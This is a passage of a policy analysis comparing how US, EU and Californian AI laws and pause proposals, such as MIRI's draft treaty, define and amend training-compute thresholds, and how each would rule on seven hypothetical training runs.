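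Checking a training run that a developer has declared is much easier than finding one it has hidden. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the European Commission's research centre, discusses the difficulties of both. For a declared run, an inspector can compare the developer's figures with the cluster operator's chip-hours. To find a hidden run, the inspector must first know where the chips are. If a developer owns its cluster, there is no outside operator to report it. SB 1047's customer checks would not have helped an inspector find that cluster, but EO 14110's requirement to report the cluster itself would have.

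SB 1047's requirement that operators be able to shut down a customer's machines would be very useful in a ban, because an operator can cut off a run within minutes even if the developer refuses to stop. But the bill required only the capability and did not specify who could order its use. A ban would have to give a named official that power and protect operators from customer lawsuits when they obey. The order should cover only the training run where possible, since the same cluster may also be running a hospital's model. SB 1047 required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, but did not expressly require the same of cluster operators.

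## Who can change the line, and how quickly?

EO 14110's threshold of 10^26 operations was a stopgap. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting, after consulting three other departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. The Commerce Department's proposed rule of September 2024 would have been the first use of this power, and would have kept the 10^26 threshold for models.

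The AI Act and the two Californian bills also allow their thresholds to be changed, because their drafters expected models and chips to improve. In all four texts the existing threshold stays unless someone changes it, but they give that power to very different people.

| Text | Who can change the compute threshold | How often they must consider it | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
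| EO 14110 (revoked) | Secretary of Commerce | "Regularly" | The order sets no waiting period |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | When necessary | Usually three to six months after the Commission adopts it |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, with a board's approval | Every year | Once the board approves it |
| SB 53 | The Legislature, on a department's advice | Advice every year | Usually the following 1 January |

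### The Commission's power

Under Article 51(3) (AI Act Service Desk), the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, which it adopts by itself under a power given to it by the EU's legislators. Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Neither can amend the Commission's number, but either can revoke the power altogether.

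No delegated act had changed the 10^25 threshold by 27 July 2026, although Epoch had counted more than 30 models above it a year earlier. The words "when necessary" let the Commission wait, and Article 51(3) gives it little guidance on whether to raise or lower the threshold. The article names two reasons for an amendment, better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes large runs common, which is a reason to raise it if the upper tier is meant only for the most advanced models.

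### SB 1047's agency and board

SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to set new compute thresholds for training and fine-tuning by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The agency would have had to consider how much compute had been used to train covered models that were reasonably likely to cause critical harm. This would have tied the thresholds to evidence of danger more directly than the other texts do. But covered models were by definition above the existing threshold, so the evidence could rarely have shown that dangerous models fell below it.

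A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each change. The Governor would have appointed five of its nine members, subject to confirmation by the state Senate: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the other two members. Members would have been barred from taking instructions from anyone or holding a financial interest in a company the board regulated. However, whoever appointed a member could have dismissed that member at will, so a governor who disliked the board's decisions could have removed a majority of it.

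The agency could not change the $100 million cost condition, so it had little room to tighten the definition. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7.1 × 10^25 operations on H100s. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 5 × 10^25, a run of that size would have cost $70 million, so the bill still would not have covered it.

If the agency missed its first deadline, the original figures of 10^26 and 3 × 10^25 would have continued to apply until it adopted a regulation. The bill had no fallback if the agency adopted a regulation on time and a court later struck it down. Read literally, the definition would then have referred to a number that no longer existed. A judge in a civil case might have restored the original figure, but a criminal defendant would have had a good argument that no limit was in force.

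### California's first review

Earlier versions of SB 53 let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power in September 2025 to meet opponents' objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Department of Technology now recommends changes to the Legislature, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that only the Legislature can adopt them.

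The first review is under way. The California Department of Technology invited comments on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and considers only those it received before 1 June 2026. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. As of early August 2026, the State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no reports as filed.

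Under SB 53, the Department should advise on a definition of a frontier model that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which favours raising the threshold as models grow. The Department must also align its advice with any definition in federal law, as far as this is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

Even if the Legislature acted promptly on the advice, the change would take about a year to take effect. If it received a recommendation in January 2027 and passed a bill that September, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that the number of released models above 10^26 operations will nearly double in that year. The Legislature could act faster with an urgency bill, which takes effect at once but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

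This slowness does little harm in a transparency law. In a ban, it would have an advantage, because nobody could loosen the limit without a public vote. But a developer that found a lawful way around the definition in January could finish many large training runs before the Legislature amended it.

### Two federal bills

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) circulated a discussion draft of a national AI law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft uses SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, but it counts a company as a frontier developer only if the company and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million in the preceding year. A startup with $3 billion from investors and no revenue would have no duties as a frontier developer, even if it trained a model above the threshold. Under SB 53,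 it would have at least the basic duties.

The draft left it to Congress to change the definitions. The director of a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have recommended updates each year from January 2028. The transparency section would have expired three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. If the draft had become law at the end of 2026, Congress would have received only two sets of recommendations before the definitions lapsed.

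The draft also included a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the bar could displace the three state laws on frontier developers.

On 23 July 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill that had grown out of the draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). By early September, it had not moved beyond its first committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

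The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the revenue condition for ordinary frontier developers. The heavier tiers depend on spending as well as revenue over the preceding three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and a "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. The startup with no revenue would therefore have the basic duties but could not be "large", however much it spent.

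Section 3(f) lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce change the compute threshold by regulation, but only to raise it. The Under Secretary must aim for a level that covers the models presenting catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. Those advances may well make models below 10^26 dangerous, in which case the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

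Section 3(f) also contains a drafting error. It refers to the threshold in "subsection (l)" of the definitions, but the bill numbers its definitions instead of lettering them. Since "l" is the twelfth letter, the reference clearly means definition 12, "frontier model", and a court would probably read it that way. Because the ban is criminal, the bill should cite its central threshold correctly and not rely on a court to fix the reference.

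Section 9 would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the section's targets. California's definition of a frontier model would remain law, but the state could no longer enforce most of the duties that depend on it.

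A state could argue that section 9 of the bill does not preempt a flat ban on training, because such a ban is not a disclosure, auditing or reporting requirement. But section 9 counts any requirement to obtain approval before training as auditing, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. A ban that let a regulator authorise particular runs would therefore be more likely to be preempted.

### Who should be able to move a ban's limit?

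Companies already press legislators to narrow definitions even when those definitions trigger only paperwork, as the amendments to SB 53 show. Under a ban, raising the limit from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 operations could be worth billions of dollars to the few companies able to use the difference. Those companies would naturally lobby any official who could raise the limit by regulation. The official may also depend on them for funding, as under the June draft, which would have let the federal center charge large frontier developers fees to cover its costs.

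Freezing the limit would protect it from that pressure, but new methods could still weaken it. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, then after two years a developer could use 2.5 × 10^25 operations to train a model that needed 10^26 when the ban began. Developers may also find kinds of training that the counting rules do not mention, which would narrow the ban without changing the number.

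A sensible compromise is to let an agency tighten the limit but not loosen it, which is the reverse of section 3(f). The agency could then respond to a new method within weeks, and companies that wanted a higher limit would have to persuade a majority of legislators in public.

An agency with this power might also lower the limit to 10^23 operations and stop university research that endangers nobody, and under a tighten-only rule it could not correct the mistake. The statute should therefore set a lowest permissible limit as well as the starting one. With a range from 10^24 to 10^26, for example, the agency could reverse its own reductions but never raise the limit above 10^26. It could still be too cautious within that range, since officials are more likely to lose their jobs over a disaster than over research they prevented. Developers should be able to challenge a reduction in court, but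 the reduced limit should apply until the case is decided.

The same restriction has to cover the counting rules. An agency that may not raise a limit of 10^26 could achieve much the same effect by exempting the computation that generates private training data. The FRONTIER Act contains a small example. Its total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification", and section 3(d) lets the Under Secretary set the criteria for what is substantial. The Under Secretary cannot lower the threshold but could still affect which models pass it. In a ban, the agency should be able to add kinds of computation to the count but need the legislature's consent to remove any.

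Timing matters more for a reduction than for an increase. Under section 3(f), an increase takes effect no earlier than 180 days after publication. If a ban also gave 180 days' notice of a reduction, a cluster at EO 14110's reporting threshold could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in that time, enough for six training runs at the old limit. A reduction should apply immediately to runs that have not started. For a run already above the new limit, the agency could order the developer to stop within a few days.

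If a court strikes down a reduction, the last valid limit should return automatically, or the original statutory figure if no later limit is valid. This would close the gap in SB 1047. It would also give companies a reason to sue over every reduction, so the lower limit needs to stay in force until the court decides.

### An agency's number in a criminal law

American courts have allowed agencies, within limits, to decide what is a crime, though many lawyers object because voters can remove legislators but not officials. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that let the Attorney General ban a new drug for a year, extendable by six months, if this was necessary to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". Congress had set the penalties and made it a crime to manufacture banned drugs, and the Attorney General only added a substance to the list.

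A tighten-only power could follow that pattern. The legislature would write the offence, the penalties and the range, and the agency would choose a number within that range after making specified findings. The agency's power would be much narrower than a power to define "dangerous" training.

The Court may become stricter, however. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), it upheld the Attorney General's power to decide how a registration law applied to sex offenders convicted before it passed. Justice Gorsuch, joined by two colleagues, dissented, arguing that Congress had let the country's chief prosecutor write criminal law. A ban's drafters could partly answer this objection by giving the power to lower the limit to an agency that does not prosecute, and by making each reduction expire after a year unless the legislature confirms it. If a reduction lapsed, the original limit would still apply.

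In the EU, the objection has a basis in the treaties, which let only the legislature decide the "essential elements" of a law. The Commission therefore cannot change them by delegated act. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 only creates a presumption, which a provider can contest. In a ban, the threshold would largely determine what is illegal, so a developer could plausibly argue that it was essential. A range in the statute would help here too, but might not be enough.

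The FRONTIER Act avoids much of the problem by naming the developer. Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce can order a company to suspend development of a particular frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Willfully breaking the order is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. But the bill's definition of a foundation model covers only those "made available or used" in commerce, which may exclude a model still in its first training run. The order also extends to later models trained "in substantial part" on the outputs of the named one, and that phrase would be much harder to apply in a prosecution.

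### An expiry date

A provisional order under Section 8 lapses after 45 days at most, and a final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding from the current facts. The government must therefore keep justifying a restriction, which is reasonable when it applies to one company's model.

A general ban with a fixed expiry date would be easier to pass, because legislators who doubt the case for a pause could vote for three years of it. But companies could spend the last year buying chips and preparing data, then start their largest runs as soon as the ban expired. They would also only need to block a renewal, which is much easier than passing a repeal, particularly in a Congress that often fails to pass even bills with wide support.

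Supporters of a pause might have to accept an expiry date to get a law passed at all. If so, the law could require a vote on renewal a year beforehand, so that legislators would not be deciding in the final week. It could also raise the limit in steps after the expiry date, for example to 2 × 10^26 operations in the first year and 4 × 10^26 in the second, instead of removing it all at once. The duties to register clusters and report planned runs should continue throughout, because without them the legislature could not tell how large an increase in compute the companies were planning.

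## How do existing proposals for a training ban define what is forbidden?

Supporters of a pause have written their own definitions of forbidden training. Most set a threshold of between 10^24 and 10^27 operations.

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce the treaty.

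### A ban that starts at 10^24

Under MIRI's draft, anyone may carry out a training run of up to 10^22 operations without telling the authorities. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, who can see all the code and training data. The treaty's technical body can ask for checkpoints during the run and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities. Runs above 10^24 are illegal unless that body makes an exception, such as for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

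*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), an earlier draft treaty, has a similar structure. It would bar states from developing AI above a "Moratorium Threshold" and require them to regulate AI above a lower "Danger Threshold".

MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American one. At $2 per chip-hour, that much compute costs about $1.4 million. With the inspectors' approval, a developer could still train a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 7 × 10^23 operations. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same data would be illegal because it takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

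Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs either, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous, so they set a compute limit below the level at which they expect danger. The margin also allows for better algorithms, which by one estimate cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. They call their figures guesses that need further study.

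The proposal describes its limit of 10^24 FLOP as slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, and gives DeepSeek-V3, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, as an example. But DeepSeek-V3 used unusually little compute for its abilities. Epoch estimates that training the largest models had already taken more than 10^26 FLOP, over 100 times the limit.

MIRI's draft relies more on arms control than on the four instruments. Its precedent for a limit below existing levels is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The draft is less strict than the treaty in one respect, because it lets people keep running the AI models they already have.

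The proposal applies to almost any AI, with no exemption for narrow models. Its drafters argue that a ban limited to machine learning might push researchers towards methods the ban did not cover. They concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, and say it should not cover programs such as spellcheckers.

The draft also restricts training methods. Any run above 10^22 operations may use only techniques on an approved list, so a developer could break the rules by trying a new training algorithm in a fairly small run. None of the four instruments has a similar restriction. Publishing the list would at least let developers know in advance which techniques are allowed.

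### Further training of existing models

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations each, and had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues do not think anyone could stop people from using those weights, but they think a treaty could prevent large modifications. Their draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for post-training, and counts any training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training.

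SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning too, but it was 300 times as high as the proposed limit of 10^23 operations. On Llama 3.1 405B, that limit would allow about 41 billion tokens of further training, less than 0.3 per cent of what Meta used originally. Meta's fine-tuning of that model on example answers took an estimated 3.5 × 10^23 operations, and the later training stages of DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 8 × 10^23, so both would be illegal. The limit would therefore stop developers from turning older models into strong reasoning models by the method DeepSeek used.

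However, the limits in Articles II and IV apply to each training run, and neither article adds up successive runs on the same weights. A developer could apply for ten post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 operations each and stay within the limit every time. The Commerce Department's proposed rule had the same weakness. The weakness matters less in MIRI's draft because inspectors must approve each of those runs and could refuse the second. But runs below 10^22 operations need no approval, so only a shortage of chips would stop someone from doing a hundred of them in a row.

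The draft also leaves a gap for synthetic data. It defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. This includes reinforcement learning and repeated self-play, but not generating text with an existing model, which changes no parameters. Read literally, the draft would let a developer use 10^24 operations to generate training data and another 9 × 10^23 for training. The EU would count both if the data stayed private.

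MIRI's draft handles number formats better than all four instruments. It counts either the total number of operations or the equivalent number in 16-bit format, whichever is higher. If one 32-bit operation is equivalent to two 16-bit ones, a developer near the limit gains nothing by switching to more precise arithmetic. An 8-bit operation still counts as one, so using less precise arithmetic doesn't lower the count either. The draft gives a conversion formula for chips, which multiplies speed by the number of bits, but not for operations.

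### Sixteen chips

MIRI's limits on chips are much stricter than EO 14110's reporting threshold for clusters, which was equivalent to about 101,000 H100s. Any set of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

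The figure of 16 H100s comes from the training limits. At half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore reach the monitored band quickly but would take much longer to reach the prohibited one.

Ten such clusters working together could do it in about ten weeks. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or are "networked to perform workloads together". The memory limit is also meant to make it harder to spread a run across several small clusters.

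Scher and colleagues admit that a threshold of 16 chips would be difficult to enforce. They think inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000, but that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite hard. They chose 16 partly because a lower number would be even harder to enforce, but they also say the treaty might eventually need to lower it to eight.

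### Presuming the worst

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could prove that a half-trained model would become one, so under Article II any unauthorised development that breaches the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

MIRI's draft goes much further than the EU's rebuttable presumption, which only adds duties. It allows no rebuttal, and Article XII lets a country respond to attempts to build superintelligence with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force, provided the response is necessary and proportionate. A laboratory that trained a weather model with 1.1 × 10^24 operations without permission would still formally have attempted to build superintelligence.

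The presumption would govern relations between states, so the rules of proof in criminal cases would not directly apply to it. A country that wrote the treaty into its criminal law should leave out the presumption and prohibit the training run itself.

The draft also lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. This allows a fast response to a new training method, but either country could restore the old thresholds by withholding approval.

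### "More powerful than GPT-4"

In March 2023, seven months before EO 14110, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the best-known call for a pause. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, but gave no limit in operations. The letter, which has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures, asked for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

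The wording was clear enough for a public appeal to a few companies, but nobody could have verified compliance with it. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training compute, and a rival lab could not have known whether its next model would be more powerful until it had trained and tested it. Critics raised this at once. Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute replied in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that total training compute was a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above "some threshold", but it did not suggest what that threshold should be.

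The campaign group PauseAI later added numerical thresholds to the same idea. The October 2024 version of its proposal would allow the training of a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 only if its safety could be guaranteed (PauseAI, 2024). A model counts as more powerful if it has over 10^12 parameters, used over 10^25 operations in training, or is expected to be more capable than GPT-4. Narrow systems, such as those that detect cancer in images, are exempt.

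The compute threshold is the same as the EU AI Act's. According to MIRI, GPT-4's training compute exceeded it, so the clause also covers somewhat smaller models that may be less capable than GPT-4.

PauseAI's proposal would ban a model that meets any one of its three conditions, which makes it harder both to evade and to obey than a compute limit alone. A mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion parameters would be illegal even if it used so few of them at a time that its training took only 6 × 10^24 operations. The third condition would also make a developer's guilt depend on what was expected, but it doesn't specify whether by the developer, a regulator or experts in general.

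PauseAI (2025), a copy of the February 2025 version on an unofficial mirror site, uses an expected score of more than 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, instead of the comparison with GPT-4. This is more precise, but a developer could stay below the threshold by leaving exam-like material out of the training data. It also covers training runs well below PauseAI's compute limit. DeepSeek reported a score of 88.5 per cent for V3, which used less than a third of that limit.

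Both versions would also require an international agency to approve training runs above a certain size, "e.g. 1 billion parameters". Parameter count is a poor measure for this purpose. A developer would need approval to train a model of that size on 20 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^20 operations and costs about $170, but could train a model with 900 million parameters for any length of time without approval.

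### A higher cap with a wider count

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised March 2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a much higher training cap of 10^27 operations. He also proposes a cap of 10^20 operations per second for running a model. The second cap is useful because more computing when a model is used can make up for less training. EO 14110 also used 10^20 operations per second, but only to decide which computing clusters owners had to report. None of the four instruments limits how fast a model may run.

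Aguirre's Keep the Future Human describes the broadest method of counting compute of any proposal. As an example of how regulators could count, it describes a "compute causal graph", which contains every digital computation whose result could have changed a given output of the model. The graph covers training, data preparation and the work of other AI models that supplied data. The count continues back through those models and stops only where a person has significantly changed the material. A computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference.

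Counting a teacher model's training compute toward its student's total would close a gap in the EU's rules, which don't count it. If a developer trains a teacher with 9.9 × 10^26 operations and then uses its outputs to train a student with 2 × 10^25, the student's total would be 1.01 × 10^27, above the cap.

But the internet now contains a lot of text that chatbots wrote and nobody edited. Suppose a developer's training data includes such text from five chatbots, each trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Under a literal reading of the definition, the new model's total is 1.5 × 10^27 operations before its own training begins. The developer could avoid this only by knowing where every page came from. A criminal law would need to count another model's operations only when the developer generated data with that model or knowingly obtained data from it.

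### When OpenAI paused its own training

OpenAI defined its 2026 pauses by activity and by model rather than by a compute threshold. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for its latest models. In September it extended the pause to other training of its most capable models, and to testing them or running them with tools.

A company can use terms like "latest" and "most capable" because its managers know which models the terms cover and can settle doubtful cases. In a law, these terms would lead to disputes, and a developer could describe the same reinforcement learning as research instead of preparation for release.

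OpenAI's choice suggests that a ban based only on the size of new training runs would miss some of what worries developers. The company was concerned about further training of existing models and about what those models did with tools, and such a ban would cover neither. MIRI's post-training limit covers some of this.

### Too low or too high?

| Proposal | Forbidden training | Other controls |
|---|---|---|
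| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | Oversight of highly capable systems and large pools of compute |
| PauseAI, 2024 | General systems above 10^12 parameters, above 10^25 operations or expected to exceed GPT-4, unless proven safe | Approval for runs above a size such as 1 billion parameters |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Runs above 10^24; post-training above 10^23 | Approval for runs above 10^22; monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s |
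| Aguirre, 2025 version | Training above 10^27 | Cap on running speed; strict liability for advanced systems |

The obvious objection to MIRI's limit is that it would stop much harmless work. Companies could keep selling models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but nobody could train a far weaker model with 2 × 10^24 operations. The protein model ESM3, at about 10^24, would have needed an exception or at least the inspectors' approval.

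Scher and colleagues reply that hobbyists would not cross 10^22 operations by accident, that existing models would remain available, and that the technical body could authorise safe applications. This is convincing for hobbyists but less so for companies and universities. A training run of 10^22 operations costs about $14,000, and an American university would need a Chinese inspector's approval for anything larger. Either country could also veto an exception for a larger medical model. These powers would give each government many opportunities to hold back the other's industry.

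Aguirre's cap has the opposite problem, because it would leave almost all current training legal. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that only two released models will be above 10^27 operations by the end of 2026. If a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations could automate AI research, the cap would have failed to prevent it. MIRI's drafters stress that a ban has to take effect before anyone trains a dangerous model, because governments would otherwise also have to control how people use it, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

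Aguirre's Keep the Future Human proposes limits on compute to prevent superintelligence, and other measures, including liability, to deal with less capable systems. Developers of highly general, capable and autonomous systems would be liable for any harm their models did, even if they had been careful. Executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases of negligence or misconduct. Models at least ten times below the compute caps would be exempt from this strict liability. For training, that means 10^26 operations or less, the same number as the American thresholds.

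Liability may make a company more careful, but it cannot compensate anyone for a catastrophe that kills the people who would sue. Aguirre's cap is therefore a reasonable choice only if models below it are unlikely to cause such a catastrophe. MIRI's drafters think nobody knows enough to conclude this about a limit far above 10^24. People's experience using models above 10^26 since 2025 is some evidence against this view, but little evidence about models several times larger or future models trained with better methods.

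*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty to try to avoid choosing between a low and a high limit. Passing a compute threshold would bring oversight, and the overseers could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. Because the threshold is only a first filter, as in the AI Act, it can be fairly low without stopping much harmless work. But the overseers would have to recognise the danger in a partly trained model and act before the run finished, while companies pressed them to wait for stronger evidence. MIRI and Aguirre both avoid these problems by fixing a limit in advance.

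## How would the four definitions rule on the same seven training runs?

Each of the four definitions contains a compute threshold, but the outcome often depends on the rest of the definition's wording. Seven hypothetical training runs show where the definitions give different results.

### Four one-sentence prohibitions

The sentences below restate each definition as a prohibition. They closely follow the wording of EO 14110 in the Federal Register, Article 51 on the AI Act Service Desk, and California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and they keep each text's terms for who is covered and when.

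- EO 14110: No company may develop, or demonstrate an intent to develop, a potential dual-use foundation model, and for now this applies to any model that was trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or using primarily biological sequence data and more than 10^23.
- EU AI Act: No provider may train a general-purpose AI model with high impact capabilities, which the model is presumed to have when the cumulative amount of computation used for its training is greater than 10^25 floating-point operations.
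- SB 1047: No developer may begin to initially train an AI model using more than 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million at average market prices of cloud compute, as reasonably assessed by the developer, or fine-tune a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations that cost over $10 million.
- SB 53: No person may train, or initiate the training of, a foundation model for which that person has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

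The EU sentence leaves out the Commission's power to designate individual models because designation requires a separate decision. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, is already a prohibition, with limits of 10^24 operations for training and 10^23 for post-training.

### The results

Unless a run's description says otherwise, the developer is a private company that plans to sell a general language model in California and the EU, and an H100 costs $2 an hour. For the EU, a company that plans to sell its model counts as a provider from the start, since the Commission expects notice before training. The larger model in run 4 and the original model in run 7 were trained legally before the ban.

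"Disputed" means that the result follows from the better reading of the text, but another reading is arguable. "Unclear" means that neither reading is clearly better, or that the result depends on facts the description doesn't give.

| Run | EO 14110 | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 2 × 10^26 on cheap chips, for $80 million | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted (disputed) | Forbidden | Forbidden |
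| 2. Planned for 2 × 10^26, stopped at 9 × 10^24 | Forbidden (disputed) | Permitted | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3. 3 × 10^26, used only inside the company | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 4. 5 × 10^24, distilled from a far larger model | Permitted (disputed) | Unclear | Permitted (disputed) | Permitted (disputed) | Forbidden |
| 5. Weather model, 2 × 10^26 | Forbidden (disputed) | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden without an exception |
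| 6. Protein-sequence model, 5 × 10^23 | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted only with approval |
| 7. 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning on another company's 9 × 10^25 model | Forbidden (disputed) | Permitted (disputed) | Permitted (disputed) | Permitted (disputed) | Forbidden |

None of the seven runs gets the same result under all four instruments. The EU has the lowest threshold for general models, but its wording clearly forbids only run 1. EO 14110 forbids six of the seven, three of them only under a disputed reading.

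The rulings in the last column depend heavily on which proposal is used. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a strict limit on training compute. MIRI's limit is 10^24 operations, another proposal's is 10^25, and the other two set 10^27. A limit of 10^27 would permit all seven runs if only each run's own operations counted.

### Run 1: cheap chips

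The developer rents a new type of chip, and at the going rate the run costs $80 million. The same run would cost $281 million on H100s. EO 14110 and SB 53 do not mention cost, and both cover the run because it uses more than 10^26 operations. The run's compute is 20 times the EU's threshold, and the developer would probably fail to rebut the presumption.

Under SB 1047, the result depends on what "average market prices of cloud compute" means. If the average covers only the type of chip the developer used, the run costs $80 million and is permitted. If it covers every chip on the market, the cost could easily exceed $100 million.

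The price phrase leaves open which chips' prices to average. Combined with "as reasonably assessed by the developer", which looks like an allowance for honest error, it lets the developer choose any reasonable standard.

### Run 2: the abandoned run

The company abandons the run after less than 5 per cent of the planned training. SB 53 forbids the run from its first day, because the company "initiated the training" and "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations.

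Under EO 14110, starting the run is a way of "demonstrating an intent to develop" a model above the threshold. The company could argue that no model ever "was trained" with that much compute, but that reading is weaker because it would make the words about intent almost redundant. Oddly, if a ban used the same wording, a company could break it by announcing a large run that it never starts.

SB 1047 is harder to apply. Its duties arise "before beginning to initially train a covered model", which suggests that starting the run is enough. But the bill defines a developer as a person who "performs" the initial training with a sufficient quantity of computing power, and this company never used that much. If both provisions apply as written, the company seems to breach its duties on the first day without ever meeting the definition of a developer.

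The EU's presumption does not apply, because 9 × 10^24 is below 10^25. On 100,000 H100s, the company would have crossed the threshold after about seven more hours of training. It would still have had to notify the Commission, because it knew that its planned total would meet the threshold. If the ban used the same trigger as that notice, "it becomes known that it will be met", it would forbid the run.

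Intent is irrelevant under MIRI's draft because the run had already reached nine times the 10^24 limit. A country that discovered the run in progress would have to report and halt it.

### Run 3: the internal model

EO 14110 covers companies "developing" a model, SB 1047 covers a developer who begins to train one, and SB 53 covers a person who "has trained" one. None of this wording requires the model to be released. The run costs about $420 million, well above SB 1047's cost threshold. MIRI's limit applies to training runs regardless of their purpose.

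The EU result depends on whether the company counts as a "provider", because the European Commission treats only some internal uses as placing a model on the market. The run is permitted if only the company's researchers use the model, and forbidden if the company uses it to answer customers' complaints.

Combining "provider" with "train" creates a further problem. Suppose the company trains the model in March for research only, then decides in June to let it answer complaints. Only in June does the company become the model's provider. A conviction would be hard to reconcile with Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, because the training was legal at the time.

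### Run 4: the distilled model

The student's training takes 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU's threshold. The EU also counts the compute used to run the teacher to generate private synthetic data, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

Suppose the teacher processes every token on which the student trains. Running a model takes a third as much computation per parameter as training it, so a teacher with more than three times as many parameters as the student brings the total above 10^25. A "far larger" teacher would certainly be big enough. The threshold and the rule on synthetic data may therefore forbid this student together, though neither would alone.

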